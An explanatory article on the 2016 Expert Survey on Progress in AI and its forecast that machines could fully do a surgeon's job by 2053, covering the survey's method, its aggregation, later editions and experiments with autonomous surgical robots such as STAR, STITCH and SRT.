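# The 2016 expert forecast that AI could work as a surgeon by 2053

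## What the researchers were asked, and how their answers became 2053

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do various kinds of human work. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 questionnaire listed four occupations, including surgeon. The organizers calculated from the answers an even chance that by about 2053 machines would be able to do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than people can. The 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates.

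*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, is the main account of the survey's first edition. The team wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues in machine learning. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded between May 3 and June 28, 2016. Most respondents (82%) worked in academia.

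A survey about the future of AI may attract people who already hold strong views on it. To limit this, the team left the subject out of the invitation, offered payment and kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes. They also checked public information on a random sample of non-respondents, who on average had more citations than respondents (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). This would matter if senior researchers expected different dates, but among respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected machines to match humans at everything.

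Respondents had twelve minutes to answer several sets of questions, and were told on the opening page to give their current best guesses. The surgeon figure therefore pools quick judgments by people who knew machine learning well but weren't asked to study surgery first.

### What "fully automatable" meant

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the definition respondents were given, which began, "Say an occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can accomplish it better and ..." Respondents were also told to "ignore aspects of occupations for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They then estimated when each of four "present-day occupations" would meet the definition: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.

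Each condition changes what the date refers to. "Unaided" rules out the surgical robots already common in hospitals in 2016, because a surgeon at a console controls their every movement. On a strict reading, it also rules out a robot that operates by itself while a surgeon stands by to take over. The questionnaire gave no further guidance on this, so respondents could have disagreed about whether a human supervisor was allowed in the room and still thought they were answering correctly.

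"Better and more cheaply" sets two requirements. A machine that operated more safely than any human but cost twice as much would not meet both, and neither would a cheap machine with slightly worse results. The definition also had no measure of "better", which could mean fewer deaths, fewer complications or shorter operations, and the comparison could be with an average surgeon or an excellent one.

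The jury clause excludes advantages that people have just for being human. A patient's mere preference for a human surgeon presumably falls under it. Reassuring a frightened patient is harder to classify, since it could count as an advantage of being human or as a part of the job that a machine would have to do well. Respondents had to decide for themselves how to treat such cases.

The phrase "feasibility, not adoption" matters most for anyone checking the forecast. The date is for when machines could do the job, whether or not any hospital buys them or any regulator approves them. The forecast could still be correct if human surgeons were performing every operation in the world in 2053. Thousands of robots in operating rooms would not prove it right if people were still directing them.

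The abstract of the 2018 paper leaves out most of this. It ends a list of activities in which researchers "predict AI will outperform humans" with "working as a surgeon (by 2053)", and the sentence gives no probability. The researchers' pooled probability reaches 50% in 2053, so the forecast gives equal odds that AI will not outperform surgeons by then. Without that figure, a reader could easily take 2053 for a deadline by which the experts expected it to have happened.

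The list also mixes tasks with occupations. Translating languages, writing school essays and writing a bestseller were "tasks", which counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do them within a year. Truck driving, retail and surgery were occupations, which had to meet the stricter test of quality and cost. AI Impacts' longer write-up, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), warns that an occupation should come later than a narrow task with a similar name, and that it is therefore very important to distinguish "math research" from "AI researcher", which appear on the same chart. The same distinction applies to surgery, because a surgeon does much more than operate.

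### Two forms of the question, two dates

Only some of the 352 respondents saw the surgeon question. To fit more questions into a short survey, the organizers sent each block to a random part of the sample. The occupations block always ran in the same order: the four named jobs, then a job the respondent chose as likely to be among the last to go, then "full automation of labor", the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, count 97 responses to that last question in 2016, before invalid answers were removed, so the 2053 figure rests on roughly a hundred people. Using a subset makes the estimate less precise, but a randomly chosen subset is still an unbiased sample of everyone who responded, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains.

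The organizers then split that hundred in half. One half got a fixed-probabilities question, which gives a probability and asks for a number of years: how long until a 10% chance, a 50% chance and a 90% chance? The other half got a fixed-years question, which works the other way round: how likely is it within 10 years, within 20 and within 50? (The 2018 paper gives the middle figure as 25, but the questionnaire has 20.) These are the median answers that AI Impacts published for the four jobs:

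| Occupation | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

For surgeons, the median answers to the first form of the question were a 50% chance by 2046, 30 years out, and a 90% chance by 2066, 50 years out. Under the second form, the median answer for 2066 was only 50%.

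In principle, answers to either form are points on the same curve of probability against time. Respondents were assigned a form at random, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Fixed-years questions produced later forecasts for most of the tasks and occupations in the survey, and the organizers had already seen the effect in trials with members of the public. The effect also seems to be larger for more distant forecasts. For truck drivers, both forms gave even odds at 10 years. For AI researchers, the fixed-years form gave only a 10% chance at 50 years, while the other form gave even odds.

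Grace and colleagues wrote that research on forecasting had documented the effect but offered no clear guidance on which form of question gives more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but the year depends heavily on that choice. Earlier surveys of AI experts had used only fixed probabilities. If this one had done the same, the published date would probably have been in the mid-2040s.

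A difference in wording may also have affected the answers. When the team asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The questions about occupations did not include this instruction, so respondents who took the risk of war or economic collapse seriously could have allowed for it in their surgeon estimates.

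### From three points to one year

Under either form, each respondent gave three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. The team turned these into a single date in three steps.

First they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero today, never falls, and climbs toward 100%:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\,dx$$

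Here *t* is the number of years from 2016 and *F(t)* is the probability that the job is fully automatable by then. The curve's two parameters are its shape, *k*, which controls how sharply it rises around its middle, and its scale, *θ*, which stretches it along the time axis. The team fitted a curve to each respondent's answers by least squares, choosing the *k* and *θ* that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

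Next they averaged the curves, taking the mean of all respondents' fitted probabilities for each year to get the aggregate forecast. Then they found the year when that forecast reached 50%. For surgeons, it was 2053, 37 years after 2016.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose there were only two respondents, and each gave the median answers in the table. Respondent A answered 10, 30 and 50 years on the fixed-probabilities form, and respondent B answered 5%, 20% and 50% on the fixed-years form. A gamma curve with shape 4 and scale 8 years roughly fits A's answers, and one with shape 1.5 and scale 42 years roughly fits B's.

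| Years from 2016 | A's curve | B's curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| 20 | 24% | 19% | 21% |
| 30 | 52% | 30% | 41% |
| 35 | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 | 73% | 41% | 57% |
| 50 | 87% | 50% | 69% |

The average reaches 50% after about 35 years, near 2051. The real calculation, which combined the answers of about a hundred people, gave 2053, so the published year is close to what one would expect from the raw answers.

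The toy example also shows how the method treats disagreement. The midpoint between A's 30 years and B's 50 is 40, but the average reaches 50% earlier because A's curve is steeper. People who are confident about a date move the 50% point closer to their own answer than people who spread their probability over a century. Neither respondent's own answer is 2051, because A thinks the job will probably be automatable by then and B thinks it probably won't be.

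For the same reason, the 2018 paper's label for these dates, "median estimates", can mislead. The 2053 date is the year the averaged curve reaches 50%, which doesn't imply that half the respondents named an earlier year and half a later one. The paper's chart of milestones also has a bar around each date, running from the year the curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. In the toy example, the bar would run from about 2038 to 2074.

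### Adamczewski's criticisms

The sharpest examination of this procedure is Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), published by AI Impacts, which was involved in the 2016 survey. The paper reanalyzes data from the 2023 edition, which the organizers had processed in the same way.

One criticism is that the gamma curve can misrepresent respondents' answers. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not three. Respondents typed in their figures and never saw the curve that would represent their opinion. Respondent A put the chance within 10 years at 10%, but the fitted curve gives 4%, which changes the odds by a factor of nearly three. Adamczewski found much worse mismatches among the real answers. One person put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

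Least squares makes such cases more likely because it gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight anywhere on the scale. A change from 94% to 99% removes most of the remaining doubt, while a change from 50% to 55% removes little of it. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor for this reason.

Adamczewski refitted the 2023 data with a better measure of error, and then with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. The aggregate forecast barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits had been acceptable. The 2023 data came from several times as many respondents as in 2016, but the method was the same, so there is little reason to think that the choice of curve accounts for much of the 2053 date.

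How to combine the curves is a more open question. The organizers took the mean probability in each year, but they could have taken the median. Adamczewski compared the two for several milestones, including surgeon. Each time, the median curve began below the mean and later overtook it, so the median gives a more confident forecast, with less probability in both the near and the distant future. The two differ because opinion is lopsided. For the early years, most people give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which raises the mean. Adamczewski preferred the median, mainly for its mathematical convenience, but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

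The strongest objection to the surgeon forecast is that a single year hides how far the experts disagree. In 2023, when respondents estimated the chance that retail sales work would be fully automatable within 20 years, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%. The 95% confidence band on the organizers' charts measures how precisely the survey estimated the average, so it stays narrow in a large sample however much people differ. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves for HLMI or for full automation of labor would fill almost the entire chart. Adamczewski advised reporting at least two points on the curve, such as the years for 20% and 80%, and never the 50% year alone, which is what news of the surgeon forecast does when it gives only "2053".

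### Whose forecast it was

Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates. The 50% point for surgeons was 31.4 years among those who had studied in Asia (about 2047), 41.0 in North America (about 2057) and 46.4 in Europe (about 2062). If the hundred or so people who saw the question were spread across regions like the full sample, each figure rests on about 25 to 30 people, so a gap of a few years between two of them means little. The evidence for a broader regional difference is stronger. On HLMI, with around 60 respondents in each region, the Asian group's date was 44 years earlier than the North American group's. The paper does not explain the regional difference, which appeared again in 2022 and 2023.

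The sample was also limited in a way that matters more for surgery, because it was drawn from NIPS and ICML, which are machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* acknowledges that people who publish there do not represent AI as a whole, and it names robotics as one of the fields a broader survey should cover. An autonomous surgeon would need dexterity as well as judgment, and roboticists know best how hard dexterity is to achieve.

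In reply, Grace and colleagues cited a survey that did include roboticists, Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2065 among Walsh's roboticists and 2061 among the other AI experts, close to the 2057 from their own sample. They called the two surveys' questions almost identical. But Walsh asked about an easier milestone, a computer able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", while the ESPAI definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The easier milestone should come sooner, yet the roboticists' date for it was eight years later, so they were probably more cautious than the closeness of the dates suggests. Grace and colleagues did allow that groups of experts might differ on questions other than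 HLMI, and surgery is plausibly one of those questions.

The 2018 paper also considered whether experts can forecast AI progress at all. It cited Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts, whose predictions were worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and conceded that AI might be even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. But it also noted that long-run progress had been steady in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and that AI's performance at games and computer vision showed similar trends, which people in the field could extrapolate. It added that an average of many guesses is usually much better than one person's guess.

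By 2025 the organizers were more cautious. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues described their respondents as experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and treated the effects of question wording as evidence against the answers' accuracy. They still thought AI researchers were among the people best placed to make an educated guess. The case for averaging the answers is weaker than it looks for the surgeon date in particular, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. If the form of a question pushes everyone who sees it the same way, adding respondents will not remove that bias.

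The 2018 paper also proposed a way to test how reliable the respondents' judgment was. They had given AI even odds or better of being able to do each of 20 of the survey's 32 narrow tasks within ten years, so those forecasts could be checked long before the one for surgeons.

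## How later surveys moved the date, and how other 2016 forecasts turned out

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, and both times the surgeon date came out later than 2053. In 2022 the team contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML the year before, and 738 of them (17%) replied (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 they added four more publication venues and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The 2022 questionnaire covered the same four occupations as in 2016 and had the same instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption (AI Impacts, 2022).

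The later estimates come from more respondents. Grace and colleagues counted 97 valid answers to the last question in the occupations block in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023. The surgeon question came earlier in the same block, so it should have received a similar number of answers each year.

### Later than 2053, twice

Grace and colleagues charted the new surgeon dates without printing the years. They report that surgeon, retail salesperson and truck driver all got later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in the 2016 one, and that all four occupations in the survey got earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022. The 2023 date for surgeons is therefore after 2053, and the 2022 date is later still. The 2023 chart lists milestones from earliest to latest, and surgeon comes just after solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (about 2050) and just before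 AI researcher.

In 2016 the even-odds date was 37 years away. Seven years later it was still more than 30 years away, so respondents had not brought the event closer as fast as the calendar had. Answers to the fixed-years question in 2022 fit this. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) gives them as roughly 50% for surgeons within 50 years, the same as the 2016 median, although 50 years now ended in 2072 and not in 2066. (HolonIQ misread the figure as the share of surgeons' work that machines would take over. It is the chance that machines could do the whole job.)

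The forecast wait dropped between 2022 and 2023, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Grace and colleagues tested it on the half of respondents who were asked the fixed-probabilities question, using trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the highest and lowest answers. The wait until a 50% chance fell by 5.92 years (p = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 11.55 years, so the true drop could be close to zero or more than a decade. The team ran the same test on 39 questions, of which about two would be expected to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance alone. Respondents also gave the number of years they expected to wait rather than a date, and the surveys were 14 months apart, so the wait would have dropped by about a year even if nobody had changed their mind about the date.

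The forecasts changed by very different amounts over those 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the same test, the expected wait fell by almost 22 years for AI researcher, 5.92 years for surgeon and 3.5 years for retail salesperson. The forecasts for truck driving, folding laundry and assembling Lego hardly changed.

A change in who answered does not explain the drop. In 2023, researchers who had published at the two original conferences and researchers from the four added venues gave dates for surgeons that differed by less than 0.2 years. Dates also moved later after 2016 among people who had already taken the survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) resurveyed some of them in 2019, and their combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2019 survey reworded several questions, including the definition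 of HLMI, so the new wording may explain some of the 14-year change.

AI Impacts ran a fourth edition of ESPAI in 2024 but still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. A newer survey of AI researchers made the news in November 2026. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported its main finding, that more than half of those questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That finding gives no date for any occupation, so the 2023 edition has the most recent published ESPAI forecast for surgeons.

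### Why a job gets a later date than its tasks

The surgeon date looks different beside the survey's two broadest questions.

| Year of even odds | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | after 2053, but earlier than in 2022 |
| HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | about 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2016 forecasts were consistent with each other: machines would probably be able to do a surgeon's job by 2053 and everything else by 2061. By 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved to 2047, while the forecast for surgeons was at least six years later. Taken literally, the 2023 forecasts contradict each other. HLMI means machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including every task in an operating room, so even odds of HLMI by 2047 imply at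 least even odds of AI surgeons by then.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some participants got the HLMI question and others got the one about occupations, so no single respondent need have contradicted themselves. But the two groups were random samples of the same population, and they were large enough that chance cannot explain a gap of about 70 years between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor. The gap has been more than 60 years in all three editions of the survey.

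Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about HLMI and full automation of labor differ. They note that only the HLMI question ruled out major disruption to science, and that the other group was asked about full automation of labor after considering particular jobs one at a time. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, they added two guesses from testing the questions on people. Respondents may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks, or they may forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

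These two guesses have opposite consequences for the surgeon date. If people forget that "every task" includes manual work, then 2047 is too early for surgery, and they answered the surgeon question more carefully. If people who read the name of a job start estimating when AI will be adopted rather than when it will be able to do the work, the surgeon date is too late. It is probably off by more than the dates for most jobs, since hospitals and regulators would be slow to let a machine operate. The published answers aren't enough to tell which happened.

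The blogger thezvi was more critical in *AI Impacts Survey*, arguing that the contrast between 2047 and 2116 "makes no sense", that researchers were probably thinking more clearly about tasks, and that the date for full automation is useful mainly for comparison with other answers to the same wording. This criticism is too harsh if extended to surgeons. Full automation of labor has to wait for the very last occupation, and respondents had just been asked to name a candidate for it, which would make anyone's answer later. Neither applies to the surgeon question, which in 2016 produced a date before HLMI. Still, the organizers would probably have got an earlier year for surgeons too if they had asked when machines could do each of the tasks that make up surgery.

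### Mathematics early, laundry late

In 2016 the same researchers also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, and some of those dates have now passed. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded the whole list in *Through a Glass Darkly*, using judges to help compare the median answers with what AI had done by then. Alexander warned that it is hard and subjective to say when AI first achieved something. The 2016 group did well, with six forecasts too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best humans at Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

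The 2022 group did badly on the same list. AI had achieved nine of the tasks by the time Alexander graded the forecasts, all sooner than the 2022 medians and eight before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. AI had already achieved some before the survey went out. A program called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, yet respondents put that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, and the median forecasts for those were between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

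Alexander's explanation is that people asked for a date tend to pick a number of years that sounds right for how hard the task seems: a few years for something easy, five or ten for something harder, fifty for something very hard. Asked again six years later, they give much the same number. Across the 32 tasks, the median date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, half as far as it would have moved if people had given exactly the same number of years again. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group were lucky in their timing, and their good score is weak evidence that 2053 is a good forecast. The surgeon date fits this explanation fairly well, since it also moved later after 2016.

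Not all the tasks slipped, though. Four of them relate to the two sides of a surgeon's work. The first date column gives the aggregate forecast, calculated the same way as the surgeon date, and the other two give the medians Alexander used.

| Task | 2016 aggregate | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | 2051 | 2027 |
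| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | about 2059 | 2066 | 2037 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | about 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | about 2028 | 2026 | 2032 |

The mathematical forecasts were much too late. The Putnam forecast required AI to perform as well as the best human entrants in a contest for undergraduates, on problems that are very difficult but have known solutions. The more demanding theorem forecast required AI to prove, routinely and autonomously, results "publishable in top mathematics journals today, including generating the theorems to prove". In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and by late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whether AI has met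 the last clause of the theorem forecast is debatable, because solving a problem that other people have posed is different from finding one worth posing. But AI met the main part of that forecast more than thirty years before the date by which it was given a 50% chance, and a system that can do research mathematics is well above the level the Putnam forecast required.

The 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT but were little more accurate than those in 2016. They predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years to solve a long-standing unsolved problem. Both forecasts are among the closest to the surgeon forecast on the 2023 chart, and both were about two decades too late.

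Folding laundry seems to have taken longer than forecast. The 2016 forecast gave even odds that AI could fold it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" within 5.6 years, or by around the start of 2022. When Alexander graded the list in 2023, no robot had done it. It is hard to prove the forecast wrong, because it was about what a leading laboratory could do if it chose to, and perhaps none had tried hard enough. But the researchers surveyed in 2022 evidently thought the problem was still unsolved, and gave it another five years.

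The dates for the other two physical forecasts have not yet arrived. One forecast gives even odds that by 2028 a two-legged robot will beat the fastest human runners over five kilometers of city streets. Between 2016 and 2022 the median forecast for this race moved back six years, as much time as had passed. The other task, truck driving, was forecast for 2027. On the 2023 chart it lies between two tasks that were each about 12 years away, which puts it near 2035, about as far off as it had been in 2016. Truck driving is the closest match to the surgeon question in form, because it is also an occupation and has to meet the same definition. Driverless trucks on a few well-mapped highways would not meet it if people still had to handle city streets, loading and breakdowns.

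### What this suggests about surgery

AI researchers in 2016 seem to have been too pessimistic about when machines would reason well and too optimistic about when they would do skilled manual work. Respondents in 2023 made a related mistake about their own work. When Grace and colleagues asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common answer was computer and mathematical jobs (91 responses), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56).

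If that reading is right, machines may be able to decide whether to operate, plan the operation and interpret scans well before 2053, but may take longer than respondents assumed to cut and stitch living tissue. An occupation counts as fully automatable only when machines can do all of it, so the date for surgeons depends on the slower manual work, and early success in mathematics doesn't by itself bring that date forward.

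The evidence on physical skills is thin because laundry is the only one of the three forecasts whose date has passed. Folding a shirt as fast as a shop assistant is also a poor model for surgery, where a slow robot might be acceptable if it were safe and cheap enough. Beating forecasts in mathematics is weaker evidence about clinical judgment than it first appears, because a computer can check a proof and an AI system can make a million failed attempts without harming anyone. A surgeon's wrong decision may not become apparent for months, and failed attempts can harm patients.

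The near-zero correlation that Alexander found is a reason to doubt any confident ranking, including one that puts dexterity last. Respondents were bad at predicting which tasks AI would master first, and predicting a later date for surgery because laundry took longer than expected is the same kind of guess. Surgical robots also have advantages that laundry robots lack, including expensive purpose-built instruments, a well-lit and tightly controlled workplace, and many recordings of experts at work.

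## Experiments in which robots stitched and operated by themselves

Many hospitals now use teleoperated robots, which a surgeon controls from a console. The best known is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. In autonomous surgery, the robot itself chooses and carries out the movements, with or without a person supervising. Headlines can make it hard to tell the two apart. In July 2026, ABC News ran the headline *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), but *World First* (Cockerill, 2026) made clear that surgeons were operating those robots.

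Robots operated autonomously on bone before they did on soft tissue. Bone keeps its shape, so a surgeon can plan the cuts from a scan and the plan will still fit during the operation. Bowel moves with every breath, contracts on its own, changes shape when an instrument pulls on it, and bleeds, so a robot that sews it has to keep measuring the tissue and revising its plan. Neighboring organs can also look alike on camera. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a 2021 review of autonomous surgery, compares the instruments to a self-driving car and the anatomy to the road, and attributes most of the difficulty to the anatomy.

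### STAR, from open surgery to keyhole surgery

The day after the survey opened in May 2016, *Science Translational Medicine* published Shademan and colleagues' *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016). The paper described operations on living pigs by the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which engineers had built at Children's National, a pediatric hospital in Washington, DC. Some respondents may have heard of the work before they answered the surgeon question.

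STAR's task was intestinal anastomosis, which means stitching two ends of bowel together. Surgeons in the United States do this more than a million times a year, and a leak from the join can be a serious complication. The researchers attached near-infrared fluorescent markers to the bowel. A camera system tracked the markers and measured the tissue's shape in three dimensions, and another sensor measured force. The software used these readings to plan where each stitch should go and adjusted the plan as the tissue moved. A robot arm then placed the stitches with a motorized suturing tool while a person monitored each step. The bowel lay outside the pig's body, where fixtures limited its movement.

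The team tested STAR on tissue removed from the body, comparing it with open surgery by hand, keyhole surgery and a surgeon using a da Vinci. They also used it to stitch together the bowel in each of four living pigs, and compared the results with the same operation done by hand. All four pigs survived without complications, according to Children's National's *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*. STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced than the surgeons' and its joins withstood higher pressure before leaking, but its fastest operation on a live pig took 35 minutes, against 8 by hand. The researchers found "no significant differences" in needle placement, as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016).

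The paper's abstract called these outcomes superior to those of expert surgeons. But *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), which describes STAR's next version, reports that the earlier version placed only 57.8% of its stitches without a person adjusting anything. Peter Kim, the hospital's associate surgeon-in-chief, said in 2016 that with the right partner some or all of the technology could reach patients within two years, but STAR was still operating on pigs in 2022.

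By then the robot could do keyhole surgery, in which the instruments enter through small openings. The bowel now hung from stitches inside the abdomen and moved as the animal breathed. One robot arm held the suturing tool and a second held the cameras. A neural network trained on 9,294 labeled examples detected the pauses between breaths, when the tissue was still enough to measure and sew.

During a pause, STAR mapped the bowel's surface and generated two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where a leak is harder to prevent. It discarded any plan in which the tool would collide with the tissue, and the operator chose from the rest. STAR then placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, pulled the stitch tight and measured the bowel again. If the tissue had shifted by more than 3 mm, the software prompted the operator to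 start a new plan. When a stitch missed, the operator moved the tool a few millimeters and had STAR repeat the stitch.

For the main comparison with surgeons, Saeidi and colleagues used artificial bowel on a platform that imitated breathing. Four surgeons each sewed the bowel with hand-held keyhole instruments and with a da Vinci surgical robot.

| Artificial bowel | STAR | Hand-held instruments | Teleoperated da Vinci |
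|---|---|---|---|
| Joins sewn | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

STAR placed 83% of its 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. The count of extra attempts makes STAR look better than it was, because a surgeon who misplaces a needle pulls it out and tries again, while STAR needed a person to correct its position. Each join took about 24 stitches, so if every stitch had an independent 83% chance of success, STAR would complete a join without a correction only about once in 80 tries.

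In four live pigs, STAR's first-attempt rate fell to 66% of 86 stitches. For safety, a person also fine-tuned the robot's starting position and approved each firing of the needle. The comparison surgeon's rate was 57%, but this came from a single operation of 21 stitches, so the difference could easily be due to chance. STAR took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took 26.

After a week the team found no visible difference in healing and tested how much pressure the joins could hold. Two of STAR's four joins and the surgeon's single join reached 1.2 psi, the highest pressure applied. STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins, but the two failures and the comparison with only one surgeon-made join make that conclusion hard to support. A 2026 review, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic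 surgery*, still described STAR as the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous assistance in surgery.

### How small failures add up in STITCH

STAR's special suturing tool made the job easier. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, instead tried to sew with an ordinary curved needle and thread, using the da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the da Vinci that laboratories can program. *STITCH* (Hari, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robot has to push the needle through, sweep the thread out of the way, pull the needle out, tighten the stitch, pass the needle between its two grippers and turn it to the right angle for the next stitch.

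Other groups had automated individual steps like these with success rates of around 90%. But six steps that each work 90% of the time will all succeed in only 53% of attempts, and a wound needs several stitches. The Berkeley team tried to reduce these failures by having the robot check its own work. A pair of cameras located the needle, and software fitted a circle to its visible part to find both ends. If the needle had not moved as it should after a pull or a handover, the robot tried again, up to five times.

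The team ran 15 trials on a soft practice pad rather than animal tissue. They told the robot in advance where each stitch should enter and leave, and the wound was raised and faced the cameras. The robot averaged 2.93 stitches before failing, with a success rate of 69.4% per stitch, and never closed the full wound by itself. Eight trials ended when it failed to insert the needle, and five when it failed to pull the needle out. When a person could step in up to twice per trial, the average rose to 4.47 stitches and the robot closed the wound in 20% of trials. A successor, *STITCH 2.0* (2025), changes how the software tracks the needle and manages the thread.

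Hari and colleagues wanted their robot to do parts of an operation while a surgeon watched, ready to take over. They did not present it as a step toward replacing surgeons, and wrote that it "may be a very long time" before fully autonomous robots are safe enough for the operating room.

### From hand-built plans to imitation learning

Engineers wrote STAR's and STITCH's procedures step by step and used neural networks for parts of the perception. A robot built that way can do little except the task it was designed for. In the alternative, imitation learning, people record many demonstrations and train a neural network, called a policy, to produce similar movements from camera images. To teach the robot another task, they record new demonstrations.

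In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate surgical tasks on the da Vinci Research Kit. Some of the robot's joints have imprecise sensors, so its estimate of where its instruments are can be wrong by as much as 5 cm. Surgeons barely notice the error because they watch the instruments on a screen and steer by eye, but a policy that learns to send an instrument to particular coordinates will miss.

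The team's solution was to predict relative movements, such as "one centimeter left of where the tool is now". If the sensors misplace the tool by an error *e* that stays roughly constant over a short movement, the error cancels out:

$$(p_2 + e) - (p_1 + e) = p_2 - p_1$$

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the tool's true positions before and after the movement. To check this, the researchers recorded a movement, shifted the robot's base joints and replayed it. With absolute positions, the average tracking error grew from 0.6 mm to as much as 2.8 mm, but with relative movements it stayed below 1 mm.

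The effect on the learned tasks was much larger. After training on 500 demonstrations of knot tying, the policy that used absolute positions tied 0 of 20 knots, and the one that used relative movements tied 18. The robot tied string on a practice pad, and the "tissue" in another task was a rubber sheet. The robot also relied on small cameras on its wrists, which surgeons don't normally use. Without them, it tied only 4 of 20 knots. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) has since reported comparable or better results without wrist cameras.

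A year later, the same line of research moved on to real organs. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the robot performed one stage of a gallbladder removal, using clips to close the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder and then cutting them. The stage has 17 steps, so the robot had to keep track of which step it was on as well as move accurately.

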